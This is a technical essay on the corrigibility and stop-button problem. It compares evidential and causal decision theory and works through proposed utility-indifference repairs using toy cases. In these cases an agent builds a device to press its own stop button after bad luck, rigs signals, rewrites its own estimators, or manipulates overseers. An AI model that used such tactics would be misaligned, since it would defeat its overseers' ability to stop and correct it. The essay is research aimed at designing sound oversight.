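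Schelling advises anyone who expects a threat to commit before the other side does. The overseers could announce that they will ignore at least one damaging run in five. That lowers r to 0.8 or less, so the agent no longer gains by doing damage. (Inspectors who can't check everything face a related choice, which economists study as inspection games.) But the announcement has to be credible, and overseers who see the agent causing harm will want to press the button every time. This now puts them in the position of Kavka's drinker. They could bind themselves by wiring the button through a device that ignores one press in five at random. But the device would also ignore one press in five when the agent is doing harm because U_N is wrong, which is the case the programmers installed the button for.

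### Commitments that depend on other commitments

The overseers would rather ignore only the damage that the agent does in order to get stopped, but this is circular as a rule about behaviour. If they would press in response to damage, the agent does damage to make them press, so under the rule they wouldn't press. But if they wouldn't press, the agent has no reason to provoke them, so any damage it does has another cause, and under the rule they would press.

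*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the same problem with the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. The paper's solution is to let each commitment depend on the other side's commitment, but not on the resulting action. A shop may respond to the text of its rival's advertisement, but not to the price the rival ends up charging. With suitable commitments of this kind, two players can reach any pair of average payoffs that is possible in the game and gives each player at least what the other can't stop them from getting.

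Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) had already shown how computer programs could do this. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player submits a program that can read the text of the other's program, cooperating if the two texts are identical and defecting if they aren't. Both players then cooperate, even though they play only once. Neither gains by submitting a different program, because the other's program would then defect.

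In the button example, the overseers could read the agent's program before the toss and commit to pressing the button as soon as there is damage, unless the program contains a commitment to do damage after bad luck. An agent with such a commitment would score −5, because nobody would stop it. An agent without one would score 5, and the overseers could still rely on the button to stop honest mistakes. If the rule works, they never have to let damage continue.

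The rule works only as well as the overseers can read the agent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and studies programs that run their opponents instead of comparing texts, so that two programs that behave alike get the same treatment. Overseers would need a similar method, since an agent that follows the original formula does damage after tails because its score rewards the damage, and its program need not mention the plan. They would have to run the agent, show it tails and see what it does, without the agent realising that the toss isn't real.

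### Races to commit

If each side does better by committing first, both have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this is a general danger for agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents give in to commitments they have learned about, so each wants to bind itself before it learns what the others have done. "First" here depends on whether an agent knew of the other's commitment when it made its own, not on clock time. In one of his examples, two AI systems rewrite themselves to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is, and when they meet years later they end up in all-out war. He thinks AI systems are more exposed to this danger than people are, since they could make a lifelong commitment by altering their own code, though he says he isn't certain that it is a big problem.

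In the coin example, the commitments would clash if the overseers bound themselves never to respond to provocation and the agent, unaware of this, bound itself to do damage after tails. Half of all tosses would then end in damage that nobody stops, and the agent would score −5. Neither side would have chosen its commitment if it had known about the other's.

But the agent has less reason to race to commit than Kokotajlo's bargainers do. Committing early doesn't in itself help the agent, because its plan only needs the overseers to keep pressing as they always have. They don't have to know about the plan or give way to it. The agent should find out their policy first if it can, because an agent that knows they will ignore provocation scores 5 by watching. The overseers do gain by committing first, and they can do so by settling their policy before they switch the agent on.

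*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve (2025)*, a forum post, originally advised each side not to simulate the other before committing. Its author later found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument and now defends only the weaker claim that a small overlap between two commitments needn't escalate into disaster. Overseers who followed the original advice would fix their policy without first working out what the agent might do to them. But an agent could follow the same advice, and then both sides would commit without having worked out what the other might do.

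Schelling noticed that the risk of a clash discourages such races because it is itself a reason not to commit. In the coin example, the risk doesn't have to be large. Suppose the overseers normally stop 95% of damaging runs, but the agent thinks they may already have bound themselves to ignore provocation. If it puts the chance that they have done so above about 16%, its estimated chance of being stopped falls below 80%, and it does better to watch the coin.

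## Evidential and causal reasoning about the button

An agent that arranges to be stopped after tails acts as though the arrangement made heads more likely. Soares and colleagues say this "seems reminiscent" of evidential decision theory, a theory of rational choice that many philosophers reject for a similar fault, and suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might help. Building the agent to reason about causes while keeping the compensation term does not fix the problem, because a purely causal reasoner with the same utility function also builds the arm.

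### Newcomb's problem

*Evidential decision theory* ranks an act by how well the agent would expect things to go if it learned that it had performed the act. *Causal decision theory* ranks an act by how good the agent expects the act's effects to be. The two rankings usually agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Nozick published the standard case of disagreement in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb.

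An agent faces an opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. It may take only the opaque box or both. Earlier, a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time, and the agent knows all this.

Let K stand for whatever the act can't influence, which here is the content of the opaque box. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, set the two theories side by side in roughly this form:

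evidential value of A = Σ P(K | A) × u(K, A)

causal value of A = Σ P(K) × u(K, A)

Each sum runs over the possible K, and u(K, A) is the utility the agent expects from doing A when K holds. The formulas differ only in the probability they use. P(K | A) is the probability of K given that the agent does A, and P(K) is not conditioned on the agent's action.

On the evidential formula, one box is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 and two boxes are worth 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000, so an evidential agent takes one box. A causal agent starts from some probability p that the million is already there. One box is worth 1,000,000p and two boxes are worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so the causal agent takes both, whatever p is.

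With these prizes, an evidential agent takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, imagines a game show whose bots predict contestants' choices from their social media accounts and are right 51% of the time. Even with $10,000 behind the second door, leaving that money has an evidential value of 510,000, compared with 500,000 for taking everything.

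### Where "managing the news" comes from

Richard Jeffrey, who set out evidential decision theory in the 1960s, saw no practical difference between preferring something as news and preferring it as an act, "for you make the news". Allan Gibbard and William Harper disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they distinguished two kinds of expected utility in 1978. V measures how good the news of an act would be, while U measures how effectively the act serves the agent's goals. They argued that U should guide choice.

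In a 1981 paper, reprinted as *Causal decision theory* (Lewis, 1988), David Lewis objected that in Newcomb problems the older theory leads to "an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters the agent can't control. Taking one box gives the agent good news about what the box contains, but it costs the agent $1,000 and doesn't change the contents.

Evidential theorists answer that agents who follow their theory end up richer. Arif Ahmed defends the theory in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). In a review, Weirich (2015) describes the book's question as whether rational choice aims for good effects or for good news. *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on the book, gives the main argument, which is that anyone can foresee that most people who take one box will leave with $1,000,000 and most people who take both will leave with $1,000. Causal theorists accept these figures but reply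 that the problem rewards irrationality, since someone who finds the million in the opaque box would have had $1,001,000 by taking both.

Ellery Eells, who developed the *tickle defence* in the early 1980s, accepted that the agent should take both boxes and argued that evidential theory supports this choice. Suppose a gene causes both a craving for liquorice and a heart disease, while liquorice itself is harmless. Eating liquorice seems to be evidence of the heart disease. But a person who has already noticed the craving (the "tickle") may learn nothing more about the gene by giving in to it. In that case, an evidential agent has no reason to abstain. In Newcomb's problem, the tickle is the agent's inclination before it decides. Once the agent has taken this inclination into account, its final choice may provide no further evidence about what is in the box.

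Gallow accepts that this sometimes works and gives three reasons why it doesn't always. The agent may be unable to observe its own beliefs and desires. It may observe them without knowing how they will settle its choice. Or it may choose without reflection, so it has no tickle to consider, and taking one box is still the rational choice under evidential theory.

Isaacs and Levinstein think that Lewis was right about evidential theory but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it. An agent that wants to know how much it will get by taking one box has some reason to look only at cases in which it does so. They also point to functional decision theory, under which an agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output. Since an accurate predictor's forecast depends on that procedure, this theory also favours taking one box, without appeal to news.

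Causal theorists can accept part of this. An agent that expects to meet the predictor has a causal reason to become disposed to take one box, because the disposition will lead the predictor to fill that box. Such a disposition is a commitment like the arm, but it benefits the agent by changing what the predictor does, whereas the arm doesn't affect the coin.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, explore another causal reason to take one box. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent should give some probability to being the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box. Overseers who test an agent with a simulated coin toss may put it in a similar position. If the agent can't tell the test from the real toss and cares how the real one goes, it has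 a causal reason to consider how the overseers will react to what it does in the test.

### Learning that nobody pressed

If the warehouse packer stays at work one morning, anyone who knows about his arrangement with his colleague can infer that the conveyor belt is running. If his employer gives the inspector the morning off, the packer also stays at work, but then his staying is not evidence about the belt.

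The do-operator expresses this difference. P(heads | no press) is the probability of heads after one learns that nobody pressed the button. P(heads | do(no press)) is the probability of heads when somebody outside the system holds the button unpressed, regardless of what would otherwise have happened to it. The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To calculate with it, one draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, which here gives

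coin → arm → button.

One then deletes every arrow that points into the button, fixes the button at "not pressed" and leaves everything else unchanged. The coin keeps its original odds because nothing now connects it to the button.

If the arm presses the button after every tails, anyone who learns that the button is unpressed can be certain the coin landed heads. But if somebody jams the button for 100 tosses, it stays unpressed every time, and about 50 of the tosses still land heads.

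| What the arm does | Chance of heads on learning "no press" | Chance of heads on setting "no press" |
|---|---|---|
| Presses after every tails | 1 | 1/2 |
| Presses after nine tails in ten | 10/11 | 1/2 |
| Presses after every heads | 0 | 1/2 |
| Presses half the time, at random | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the same notation, an evidential agent ranks an act A by E[u | A], and a causal agent ranks it by E[u | do(A)]. The chance of the million rises to 90% when an agent learns that it is taking one box, but does not change when an outside intervention sets its act to "one box".

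### Two places to condition

The compensated agent ranks its first actions by E[U_N | no press; a₁]. Evidential and causal theorists disagree about how to treat the agent's act, a₁, but neither theory requires the agent to average only over cases in which nobody presses the button. The designers imposed that condition on the oversight event by writing it into the compensation term f.

To separate the effects, suppose building the arm reduces U_N by 1. The first case is an evidential agent with ordinary U_N and no compensation. It decides before the toss, and building the arm is no evidence about how a fair coin will land. Building the arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4, while watching is worth 5, so the agent doesn't build it. A causal agent calculates the same values. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains why the two theories must agree here. Evidential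 theory requires the states in a decision problem to be probabilistically independent of the acts, and causal theory requires them to be causally independent. The coin is independent of the arm in both senses.

If the causal agent has the compensated utility and builds the arm, the compensation raises its payoff after tails to the 9 it receives after heads. Building therefore scores 9, while watching scores 5.

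| Agent | Utility function | Watch | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Ordinary U_N | **5** | 4 |
| Causal | Ordinary U_N | **5** | 4 |
| Evidential | Compensated | 5 | **9** |
| Causal | Compensated | 5 | **9** |

The causal agent reasons correctly about causes, but its utility function is faulty. The agent knows that the arm doesn't affect the coin. But the arm does cause a press after tails, and the press causes a payment of 9. Building the arm therefore raises the agent's expected utility and isn't merely good news.

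The resemblance to evidential theory is still real, and Jeffrey's measure of news value explains it. The news value of any proposition, whether or not it describes an act, is how well the agent would expect things to go if it learned only that the proposition was true. Under U_N, the proposition "the agent builds the arm and nobody presses" has a value of 9, which is exactly the compensated score. The proposition "the agent builds the arm" has a value of 4, which is the number an evidential agent would use. The compensated score thus treats "nobody presses" as though it were part of the agent's act.

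The tickle defence fails for the compensated agent. Even if the agent knows its own inclinations perfectly, and so learns nothing new from its choice, the coin and the button remain connected through the arm. Gallow's more lenient view of news doesn't justify the arm either. He argues that causal theorists are wrong to ignore all news, because an agent should care about evidence that its act will improve matters. But he agrees that it should ignore news about what the world has already provided or will provide regardless, and how the coin lands is news of that kind.

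Counterfactual reasoning can help if designers apply it to the press. Ranking first actions by E[U_N | do(no press); a₁] gives 4 for the arm and 5 for watching, and later proposals build on this idea. (Changing only the bonus inside f isn't enough. The agent would still receive 4 after tails instead of −1, and the arm would score 6.5.)

### An evidential agent that rigs a signal

The evidential agent with ordinary U_N did not build the arm because building it was no evidence about the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case in which tampering with a signal does count as evidence. Captors toss a coin and will free their prisoner, John, if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, a light flashes in his cell in each of two rounds. After heads the light is green 90% of the time, and after tails it is red 90% of the time. Whenever John sees red, he may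 pay $1 to rig the device so that it will flash red in any later round. The captors erase his memory after each decision, and he is certain that he will decide the same way every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

If John doesn't pay, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, the light may be red only because he rigged it in the previous round, so it is weaker evidence of tails. His estimate then falls to between 50% and 90%, or about 87% if he gives every red flash equal weight. An evidential agent that cares enough about torture therefore pays, while a causal agent keeps the dollar because paying doesn't affect the coin.

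This case is closer to the arm than Newcomb's problem is, because John pays to spoil a signal. However, it depends on John not knowing which round he is in and making the same choice in both, whereas the agent at the button acts once, before any signal arrives. If an evidential agent lost its memory between decisions, or shared those decisions with copies of itself, it would be less safe to assume that it leaves signals alone. Isaacs and Levinstein mention a version with a twin in place of the memory loss. This is a serious qualification for AI agents because successful software normally exists in many copies, as Oesterheld (2019) notes in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*.

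The argument also relies on a disputed view of evidence. Some philosophers hold that seeing red now tells John only that he sees red at least once. On that view, his chance of torture is about 84% whether or not he pays, and an evidential agent keeps the dollar too. Ahmed would apply the charge of ostrich-like behavior only to a theory that recommended changing one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. Evidential theory doesn't recommend such pills, because taking one is no evidence that things are fine.

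### When an overseer computes the reward

In the button example, the designers fixed the formula in advance. In other systems, an overseer scores each action after the agent takes it. Oesterheld studies *approval-directed* agents, which choose the action they expect the overseer to score highest. He uses them as a model of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

He assumes that the overseer tries to estimate how much utility the agent achieved. She can calculate the reward R as E[U | a, o] or as E[U | do(a), o]. Here U is the utility she cares about, a is the agent's action, and o is what she observes of its results. The agent can choose its action by E[R | a] or by E[R | do(a)]. The overseer and the agent may therefore follow different decision theories, and what the overseer observes determines which theory governs the agent's behaviour.

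Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the overseer sees how much money the agent got. Knowing the action then adds nothing to her estimate, so both of her formulas give the same reward. The agent's choice therefore depends on its own decision theory, and it takes one box if that theory is evidential and both if it is causal.

Suppose instead that the money goes into a hidden investment, and she sees only which boxes the agent took. If she uses the conditional formula, she pays 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two. A causal agent then takes one box, because doing so causes the larger reward. If she uses the do-operator and puts the chance of the million at one half, she pays 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for two, and even an evidential agent takes both.

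| Overseer sees | Overseer's formula | Evidential agent | Causal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | Either | One box | Both boxes |
| Only the action | Conditional | One box | One box |
| Only the action | With do-operator | Both boxes | Both boxes |

The result holds even if the overseer knows things that the agent doesn't. By the law of total expectation, the agent can't expect the overseer's extra knowledge to raise or lower the estimate on average.

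An overseer who is a causal decision theorist agrees that, once the agent has acted, the conditional formula gives the most accurate estimate of what it achieved. But if she sees only the action and bases the reward on that estimate, she trains the agent to take one box, which she considers a mistake. To train it to take both boxes, she has to give rewards that she believes misstate the results.

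Making the agent causal doesn't help because the compensation term f depends on a₁ and not on the coin, so it works like an overseer who sees only the action. Suppose an overseer scores each plan before the toss by its average result in the runs that nobody stops. The arm gets a reward of 9 and watching gets 5, so any agent that wants the reward builds the arm. If she instead scores each plan by how it would do with the button held unpressed, the arm gets 4 and watching gets 5. She can also wait for the toss and set the reward equal to the U_N the agent actually achieved. The arm then gets 9 after heads and −1 after tails, or 4 on average, and neither a causal nor an evidential agent builds it.

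Oesterheld's two formulas differ in how the overseer treats the agent's action, but the arm's effect depends on how she treats the button press. An overseer who strictly followed causal theory, using do(a) for every action, would still pay 9 for the arm if she averaged over the runs that nobody stops.

A person who read the plan would probably reject a device that presses the agent's own stop button after bad luck. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* suggests that approval tends to fail gracefully: if an apathetic overseer judges proposals only superficially, the agent becomes lackadaisical but not hostile. This is less reassuring when the approval comes from a statistic. Because an average over unstopped runs consistently scores the device higher than watching, the agent can exploit that flaw.

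Oesterheld leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes existing reinforcement learning algorithms, a question that Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) take up in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. He advises designers who want the overseer's judgement to prevail to have her assign rewards before she sees any results, though this makes the rewards less accurate and may slow learning. With the button, this advice has another drawback, because an overseer who scores plans in advance gives her formula full control over the agent, even if the formula mishandles the press. If she waits for the results, the arm no longer benefits the agent, but in a Newcomb-like problem the agent's own decision theory would again determine what it does.

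## Repairs that replace conditioning with counterfactuals

The compensation term f gives a stopped agent the average U_N of the runs that nobody stops. Several researchers have proposed giving it instead the U_N it would have achieved in this particular run if it had kept working. Their proposals differ mainly in how much information they hold fixed when estimating that value. The coin and arm example is a good test of these repairs. If using the arm lowers U_N by 1 and a shutdown is worth 3 under U_S, the original f gives 5 for watching and 9 for the arm. The arm's true value is 4, so a repair has to score it below watching.

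### A signal that occasionally fails

Armstrong's own version relies on an unreliable wire. A press sends a signal to the agent, and with some tiny probability the signal fails to arrive. The agent then carries on with U_N even though somebody has pressed. His short note *indifference utility functions* gives the payment for a press that does get through. In the notation used so far, it is

C = E[U_N | press, signal fails; a₁] − E[U_S | press, signal arrives; a₁].

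As before, the U_S part cancels, which leaves

score = P(no press) × E[U_N | no press; a₁] + P(press) × E[U_N | press, signal fails; a₁].

With the arm in place, the runs without a press are all heads, worth 9 each. The runs with a press are all tails, and in the rare ones where the signal fails, the agent gets −1. The score is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4, so the agent watches the coin. The tails runs are still excluded from the runs without a press, but the score now counts them at their own value of −1.

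This works only because the wire fails as often after heads as after tails. In his original paper, Armstrong proved that the payment can average over many histories in this way, provided that the random event is independent of everything before it. An agent that can tamper with the wire breaks this condition. It can have the button pressed in every run and make the signal fail only after heads. The runs with a failed signal are then all heads, and the score is back to 10, minus whatever the agent loses by tampering. The agent doesn't need to make failures more common. If the wire fails once in a million runs, the agent only has to move those failures to runs in which the coin lands heads.

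Benja Fallenstein, one of Armstrong's co-authors on *Corrigibility*, found no way to build an outcome pump if the agent can't touch the wire, though he had no proof that none existed. He did find a bet that would ruin the agent. The agent promises a businessperson that it will have its own button pressed. If the signal arrives, the agent will give her everything it owns. If the signal fails, she will give the agent everything she owns, which is ten times as much. She accepts because she knows that the signal almost never fails.

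Suppose the agent owns 100 units and the wire fails once in a million runs. The bet then loses almost exactly 100 units on average. If nobody presses the button, the score uses the wire's true odds and reflects this loss. But once somebody presses it, the score counts only runs in which the signal fails, and in those the agent gains 1,000 units. The bet is therefore attractive only if the button is pressed, which gives the agent a motive to get it pressed, even though the design was meant to make it indifferent to the button.

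Armstrong and O'Rourke think designers may want the disbelief behind such bets, and they list it among the goals of indifference methods. That seems fair for a system that never meets anyone to bet with, but an agent can make the same mistake without being offered a bet. For example, it may skip the work of making its machinery safe to abandon because it acts as if nobody will ever stop it.

### Planning as if a press would change nothing

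MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced *Corrigibility* in October 2014, before its formal publication. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where three of the four authors worked.) In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader called Karl suggested a repair that needs no wire. If nobody presses, the agent receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives

U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + max U_N(a₁, o, ·) − max U_S(a₁, o, ·),

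where each maximum runs over everything the agent could do next, given its first action a₁ and its observation o. After a press the agent picks the action that U_S ranks highest, so the two U_S terms cancel. It is left with the best U_N it could have achieved from that point if it had kept its old goal. Karl's agent therefore plans as if a press would not change what it is trying to do.

The observation o includes the coin. After tails, the best available U_N is −1, so the agent receives 3 − 1 − 3 = −1. The arm scores 4 and watching scores 5.

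Karl's agent also has more sensible views about the button. Offered the earlier bet, which wins 1 unit if nobody presses and loses 100 if somebody does, it uses the true odds of a press and refuses. But it is wrong about its own future. It plans as if it would go on working after a press, so it expects to win a bet that wins 1 unit if it is still working tomorrow and loses 100 if it isn't, and it accepts.

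Nor does it care whether it will be able to stop. An unstoppable helper might add 1 unit of U_N and cost 20 units of U_S in the event of a press, and Karl's agent would build it. Another reader dealt with this by giving the two goals fixed weights. Before it knows about the press, the agent ranks plans by

(1 − p) × E[best U_N; a₁] + p × E[best U_S; a₁],

where p is a constant that the designers choose. Karl's agent is the limiting case as p goes to zero. With p at 0.1, the helper gains 0.9 and loses 2, so the agent doesn't build it. The arm still fails. With p at one half, it scores 3.5 and watching scores 4.

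### Setting the press by intervention

Nate Soares welcomed this idea and rewrote it with the do-operator:

U = U_N + E[U_S | do(press)] if nobody presses,

U = U_S + E[U_N | do(no press)] if somebody does.

Each branch adds what the agent would have expected under the other goal if an outside intervention had set the button the other way. Soares thought this seemed to meet all five conditions. He also warned that it probably had other undesirable properties, since he and his colleagues had taken a while to notice the problem of managing the news in their first version.

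The coin example shows one such property. Soares explained that the agent calculates these expectations from its model of the world before the observation, which here means before the toss. Watching then gives 13 after heads and 3 after tails, an average of 8. Using the arm gives 9 + 3 = 12 after heads. After tails, it gives 3 for shutting down plus 4, the arm's average U_N over both sides of the coin, for a total of 7. The arm averages 9.5, so the agent prefers it to watching. The do-operator has removed the false link between the button and the coin, but the agent still replaces a bad result with an average one.

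For longer tasks, Soares suggested a separate correction for every partial history. If the coin lands tails one step before the press, tails is already on the record, and the correction is −1 instead of 4. The arm then scores 7 and the agent watches. So whether this repair works depends on whether the bad news is recorded before the press.

Armstrong found another fault, which doesn't depend on the coin. Suppose that the button is certain to be pressed, that U_N is otherwise 0, and that somebody offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 unit now and gets 2 back if the observation is anything other than a press. The agent will observe a press and would lose 1 unit, so it refuses. Now suppose the agent instead gets the 2 units back if its observation *doesn't count as* a press. To value U_N, the agent imagines that the same observation doesn't count as a press. The deal would then yield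 −1 + 2 = 1, so the agent accepts. But the observation does count as a press, so the agent loses 1 unit every time it takes the deal.

Soares tried to rescue the design by splitting the observation into P, which records whether a press has officially occurred, and R, which covers everything else, including the sight of people pushing the button. The intervention changes only P. The agent therefore takes a deal that depends on P but turns down one that depends on what people physically do, because it still sees them push. Soares conceded that his agent was open to blackmail, because anyone can influence the agent by promising great things in the world where people push the button but P reads "not pressed". One fix would be to have the agent act as though nobody could base a deal on P, but he called this "horribly hacky" and very difficult to set up. Armstrong considered a rule against deals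 that exist only because of some quirk in the agent's algorithm, but thought it too rigid.

An agent using Karl's formula rejects both versions of the deal because the formula evaluates U_N at the observation the agent actually makes. But the agent would accept a third version that pays 2 units if it is still working tomorrow.

### An agent that edits its own estimates

All these compensatory rewards depend on expectations that, in practice, the agent itself has to calculate. In 2016, Armstrong pointed out in *Double indifference is better indifference* that this gives the agent another way to increase its reward. The arm changes which runs go into the average, but an agent that can rewrite itself could instead change how it estimates that average.

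His follow-up, *Example of double indifference*, works through a case with a fair coin. The agent earns 1 unit if the coin lands heads, but before the toss somebody will change its goal so that it earns 1 for tails instead. The compensation is the expected value of the old goal minus that of the new one, or ½ − ½ = 0, so the agent expects a total of ½. Now suppose it first rewrites itself to be certain of heads. The compensation becomes 1 − 0 = 1, and by the estimate the agent makes before the rewrite, its total rises to 1.5. Its false certainty will lead it into bad bets later, but a large enough compensation outweighs those losses.

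Armstrong's remedy is to compensate the agent a second time, for the change of estimator. This second compensation subtracts the compensation the agent expects under the new estimator and adds what the old estimator would have calculated. In the example it is 0 − 1 = −1, which brings the total back to ½. It leaves every other effect of the change alone, so the agent can still adopt a more accurate estimator to make better decisions. But an agent could then adopt a bad estimator just to be compensated for switching back, so the full formula also subtracts all later compensation for changes of estimator. Armstrong shows that ordinary compensation is enough if each estimator expects its successor to agree with it on average.

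In the comments on the first post, Jessica Taylor asked whether any of this dealt with the older problem. In her example, an agent that makes paperclips builds a helper and then goes to sleep. The helper receives between 1 and 10 units of material, each amount equally likely, and makes one paperclip from each unit. It can also press a button that changes the agent's goal to making staples. If the helper never presses the button, the agent expects 5.5 paperclips. If the helper presses it whenever it receives 5 units or fewer, the runs without a press average 8 paperclips, and the score also averages 8 under the usual compensation.

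Armstrong replied that he had left out the unreliable wire. With it, the pressed runs count at their own average of 3, and the score is ½ × 8 + ½ × 3 = 5.5. Taylor then worked out that if the agent makes all its choices before any news arrives, its score with the wire equals E[U_N | do(signal fails)], so the rare failure is a physical substitute for an intervention. She added that one could drop the wire and rank plans directly by E[U_N | do(no press)], under which the agent watches the coin. Taylor's version passes the coin test without having to record the news first because it uses the intervention to score the whole plan, whereas Soares's uses it only to calculate a compensation term.

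Armstrong replied that such an agent would bet at any odds against its goal ever changing. Later that month, in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, Taylor added an objection she credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The agent plans for a world in which people push the button and the button doesn't move. People in that world may try other means, such as bombs.

Suppose people want to stop the agent in half of all runs, and that if the button fails they bomb the agent, which cuts its U_N from 10 to 0. Leaving people alone then gives an expected U_N of 5. Manipulating them beforehand, so that they never resort to force, gives 9 if the manipulation lowers U_N by 1. The agent therefore manipulates them, even though the real button works and they would hardly ever need the bombs. One could tell people not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor thought this brittle and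 unrealistic.

The trouble comes from intervening on the button while leaving people's wishes as they are. *stop button towards a causal solution*, a later LessWrong post, intervenes on the wishes instead. A commenter tested this on an agent that has just had a setback and considers acting scary to get itself stopped. The commenter concluded that this wouldn't raise the agent's score, which depends only on wishes set by the intervention, not on wishes the agent provokes. The change probably answers Yudkowsky's objection too, since people who have no wish to stop the agent won't bomb it. But it requires designers to define what counts as wanting a shutdown, which is much harder than defining a button press.

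### Compensation at the moment of the press

In November 2025 Vladimir Slepnev posted a toy model on LessWrong after reading the dialogue in which a computer scientist keeps proposing repairs. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute between his arrival and midnight. Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and a device adjusts his pay so that he expects to earn the same as before. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, the device adds £10.

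The device uses Bob's position and the traffic *at the time of the press*. Suppose he learns at ten o'clock whether the road is clear or jammed, with even chances of each. The bridge is 20 minutes away and worth £100 if the road is clear, or 60 minutes away and worth £60 if it is jammed, so he expects £80. He asks a friend to press the button if there is a jam. The original compensation would then pay him £100, the average of the runs without a press. Slepnev's device takes the jam into account and makes the cathedral worth £60, so Bob averages £80 with or without his friend.

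The same holds for any rule about when to press. At each moment Bob has some expected earnings from the bridge, and a press leaves him with exactly that amount. Good and bad news move the amount up and down, but his expectation already allows for both, so the movements cancel on average. He therefore can't raise his expected earnings above the £80 he started with by choosing when to press.

However, the timing has to be exact. If the coin lands and the arm presses in the same instant, the agent learns of both at once, and the designers have to decide whether the payment reflects the agent's prospects just before that instant or just after.

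| Payment after a press is based on | Agent receives after heads | Agent receives after tails | Score for the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the runs without a press | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Prospects just before the toss | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Prospects just after the toss | 9 | −1 | 4 |

Watching scores 5, so in the middle row the agent still builds the arm. The remaining effect is much weaker than an outcome pump. For a prize W with probability q and nothing otherwise, pressing after every loss scores qW + (1 − q)qW, which is always less than twice the true value qW. Under the original compensation, a one-in-a-billion chance of 10 could beat a sure 9, but here that chance is worth at most two-billionths of 10.

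Bob can also gain if he hears about the jam on his own radio and gets the button pressed while the device still values his journey at £80. He then averages ½ × 100 + ½ × 80 = £90. A device that accounted for Bob's habits would treat the press as evidence of a jam and pay him only £60. Slepnev also allows for an actuary who works out the payment afterwards, knowing everything that happened. Past traffic is easy to check, but it would be harder to establish what a very capable agent could have achieved, particularly if the agent knows more about its prospects than the actuary ever will.

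*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, another of Armstrong's proposals, addresses the related question of which information the agent's compensation should depend on. He first considered using particular outcomes, such as the result of a lottery, but it wasn't clear how to choose them in general. He therefore proposed sorting outcomes by utility and undoing the effect of the agent's actions separately at each utility level.

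Slepnev recognised that his idea was close to Armstrong's utility indifference with a known fix for managing the news. He believes it fully solves the narrow problem of switching between two goals without giving the agent a reason to control the switch, and he wondered why the book treats that problem as open. Armstrong and O'Rourke had published a formal version for a switch at a fixed time. If R is the old reward, R′ the new one and h the history up to just after the switch, the payment is

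C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h),

where V* is the most the agent could expect from R, and V is what it does expect from R′. They prove that the agent pursues R optimally before the switch and R′ optimally afterwards. They also note a weakness, which is that an agent that deleted C from its own program would expect to lose nothing by it. Shrinking the second term very slightly would make the payment more stable.

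The agent still has no reason to prepare for being stopped. Suppose a detour adds 1 minute to Bob's trip to the bridge but brings him 20 minutes closer to the cathedral. If the chance of a press is 90%, the detour saves 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 1 = 17.9 minutes on average. Bob won't take it, because his pay depends only on how far he is from the bridge. Slepnev himself cites this as a sign of how complete Bob's indifference is.

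### Indifference against sane bets

So far each design has either accepted absurd bets or kept some interest in the button. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a LessWrong post, proves a general conflict between two conditions:

- *Sane pure bets*: if two actions make an event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- *Weak indifference*: if one action has a higher expected utility than another in the cases where the event occurs, and also in the cases where it doesn't, the agent prefers it, however the two actions affect the event's probability.

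In the proof's example, Northland and Southland are at war. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is such a persuasive peacemaker that whichever country he visits will probably surrender, and he charges a small fee to carry a bet against that country.

| Courier goes to, with a bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
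|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland, Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland, Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland, Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland, Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

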